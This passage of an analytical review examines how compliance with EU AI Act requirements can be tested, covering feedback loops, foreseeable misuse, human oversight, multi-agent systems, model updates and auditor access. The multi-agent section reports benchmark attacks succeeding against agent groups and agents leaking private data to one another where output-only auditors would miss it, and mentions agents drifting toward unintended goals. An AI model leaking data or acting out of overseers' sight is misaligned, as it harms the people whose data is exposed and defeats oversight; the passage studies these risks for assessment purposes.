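| Measures against systemic risks | 55 | 1.06 |
| Watermarking | 50 | 1.03 |
| Summary of training data | 53 | 1.00 |

Five of the eight requirements come from Articles 50, 53 and 55 and don't apply to most of this work. For example, a team that predicts traffic with GPT-2 doesn't provide a model with systemic risk, and its forecasts contain no text to watermark. The difference between the first two rows is more informative because both requirements would apply to a high-risk traffic system.

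Conti and colleagues blame research priorities rather than missing technology because a few papers achieved the top score. Their table supports this only for accuracy and robustness. No paper scored above 4 for the Article 55 requirements or above 3 for attack tests of the whole pipeline. Methods for testing accuracy and robustness are also the most advanced, so the review can't show that the other requirements are equally feasible.

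### Feedback loops

Some requirements concern interactions between a system and the people around it, which a test of one property can't capture. For example, Article 15(4) covers systems that keep learning after sale. *It's complicated* (2025) explains that providers must prevent biased outputs from shaping what these systems later learn from, or at least keep that risk as low as they can. A CV tool creates this risk if it learns from the careers of the people it recommended, because it has no data on how the people it rejected would have done.

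The closest method is to simulate several rounds of learning. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes five types of loop by the part of the system that a decision affects, which helps a provider decide what to simulate. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that a test on fixed data can find existing bias, but only a live or simulated test can show how the bias grows.

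The result of a simulation depends on its assumptions. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants are equally qualified, but a hiring tool gives 60% of the interviews to the first group. If each round of learning squares the odds that an interview goes to the first group, that group's share rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. If each round only reproduces the previous pattern, the share stays at 60%. A test before release gives 60% in both cases, and real data can show which assumption was right only after the tool has rejected applicants.

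Gardhouse and colleagues object that the rule deals almost exclusively with bias, so it doesn't cover an agent that gradually starts to pursue its goal in unintended ways. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes longer loops, in which one model's errors enter public data and then the training of later models, and no single provider could measure these loops.

### Foreseeable misuse

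Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A tester can usually measure the effects of a specific misuse, such as a manager using a CV-screening tool to decide whom to dismiss. But there is no accepted way to show that a provider has identified every reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Incident records are a good start for identifying foreseeable misuse. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts them into intended use and misuse, and records whether the misuse came from the deployer, a user or a third party. Its coding rules exclude judgments about whether a misuse was foreseeable, because that is a legal question. Incident records also can't include misuse nobody has noticed, which is a serious limitation for a new kind of product.

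Checklists can prompt a provider to think of more cases. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* offers one for recruitment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has another for developers who argue that their model can't help with cyberattacks. Developers using this checklist mark every step in their argument that assumes they have identified all relevant cases. This shows a reviewer where to look but doesn't test the assumption.

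Software engineers sometimes estimate how many defects they have missed by comparing two independent inspections, and a provider could estimate how many misuses it has missed in the same way. If one team lists 30 misuses, another lists 24 and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The teams have found 36, so about four are missing. This assumes that every misuse is equally easy to think of. Unusual ones are harder, so the true total is probably higher.

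### Whether human oversight works

A person who can override a system may still fail to do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing an algorithm's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. In a randomised study cited by *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure doesn't show whether the assistance increased or reduced errors overall.

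The closest method is to plant errors and count how many the overseers correct. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), success depends on whether the errors are detectable, the overseer has the skill to identify them and the available interventions work. The provider controls only part of this, since the deployer chooses and trains the staff. A good result at one hospital may not apply to another.

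If the system is normally wrong in 1% of cases, a test with 20% errors will also keep reviewers unusually alert and probably overstate the share of errors they catch. Measuring that share to within ten percentage points takes about 100 errors, which means about 10,000 cases at the 1% error rate. A large hospital could collect that many over several months, but a small employer never could.

The recruitment checklist covers things that are easier to verify, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the tool shows alternatives instead of a single prediction. These precautions are sensible, but someone still has to measure whether they help.

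### Systems of several models or agents

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. Models have since become far more capable, but testers still face the problem that success in one setting may not predict success in another.

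Combining several agents makes prediction harder still. If ten agents each complete their step correctly 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole process succeeds about 90% of the time. The actual rate may differ because a later agent may correct an earlier agent's mistake, or agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

The closest method is a benchmark that runs the agents together. Li and colleagues found nine. In one, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single coding agent and 83.7% of the time against a centrally coordinated group. In another, auditors who looked only at the final output would have missed 41.7% of privacy violations, because the agents also leaked data to one another. A provider should therefore record and test the messages between agents. However, all nine benchmarks use simplified environments with limited tools, and none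 tests how one agent's failure spreads through a whole system.

Human oversight is also harder to assess for AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier whose output goes to a person. An agent might send 50 emails before anyone reviews them.

### Evidence after an update

Test results apply to the version the provider tested, but many CV tools rely on a language model that another company may update several times a year. The closest method is regression testing, which means running the same tests on the new version and comparing the results case by case.

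Suppose the old and new versions of a system both answer 940 of 1,000 cases correctly, but the new one corrects 30 old errors and makes 30 new ones. Accuracy is still 94%, although the result has changed for 60 people. If most of the new errors affect applicants over 50, the update has created a problem that overall accuracy doesn't show. The provider should report both the accuracy and the number of changed results.

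Regression tests can't detect changes in behaviour that they don't cover, and the most informative evidence, such as a user study or an attack designed for the system, is too expensive to repeat after every update. There is also no accepted measure of how much a model must change before the old evidence no longer applies. A proposal in the same collection as Vanschoren's study would classify modified general-purpose models as new ones based on changes in their behaviour, but providers of high-risk systems have no equivalent. They can ask the supplier to keep the old version available while they test the new one, but they can't always insist on it.

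### What assessors can see

Verma, Padh and Thelisson explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that companies rarely share the results of internal audits, and that outsiders don't consider these audits independent. External auditors need data, documentation and logs, but often find them incomplete because developers regard documentation as slow and optional.

Article 74 of the Act solves part of this problem by allowing a national authority to obtain the documentation and the training and test data for a high-risk system, and to request the source code if other checks prove insufficient. But the maker of a CV tool can't hand over the training data or weights of a language model that it only rents. No outside body examines employment and credit systems before sale, so these powers usually matter only afterwards.

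Researchers and journalists have no such powers, though they can sometimes audit a system from its outcomes. Verma and colleagues mention the news organisation ProPublica, which found racial bias in COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending. Such an audit needs records of many decisions, which a rejected job applicant can't get.

### Should the law wait for better methods?

The Commission justified postponing the high-risk rules partly by the lack of standards. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a company can't plan for a test that doesn't exist, and an authority that penalises it for choosing the wrong test would be punishing it for bad luck. Imposing a duty early can also entrench a poor test, because companies will optimise for whichever test authorities accept. Vanschoren warns that classifying too many models as systemic risks could disproportionately burden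 smaller developers.

By contrast, Prandi and colleagues tell companies not to wait for perfect benchmarks. Verma and colleagues cite an argument that people have room to develop and validate methods because the Act doesn't specify how to achieve explainability. The European standards bodies took emergency measures to speed up their work after missing two deadlines, which suggests that legal deadlines have some effect.

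Legal requirements have a mixed record of producing new tests, however. The Act and its Code prompted COMPL-AI and the dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues, but both mainly reorganise existing benchmarks. Some newer tests have other origins. RepliBench, for example, comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which is outside the EU. Public research funding may therefore be more effective than a legal duty at producing a metric where none exists.

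Waiting for more research is least useful where only the threshold is missing. Researchers can measure how many errors human overseers catch, but someone still has to decide how many they may miss. Access to models is also a legal problem, and the EU could solve it by requiring model suppliers to support tests by companies that build on their models.

Where experts dispute a method's validity, a compulsory pass mark would do more harm than good. It would be better to require providers to publish the method, the result and the known weaknesses, so that others can compare methods on real products. Article 9(8) already requires metrics and thresholds, with no exception for properties that are hard to measure. A provider can honestly meet this requirement with a narrow claim, such as that recruiters caught at least 80% of a listed set of planted errors, as long as it doesn't present this as proof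 that oversight works in general.
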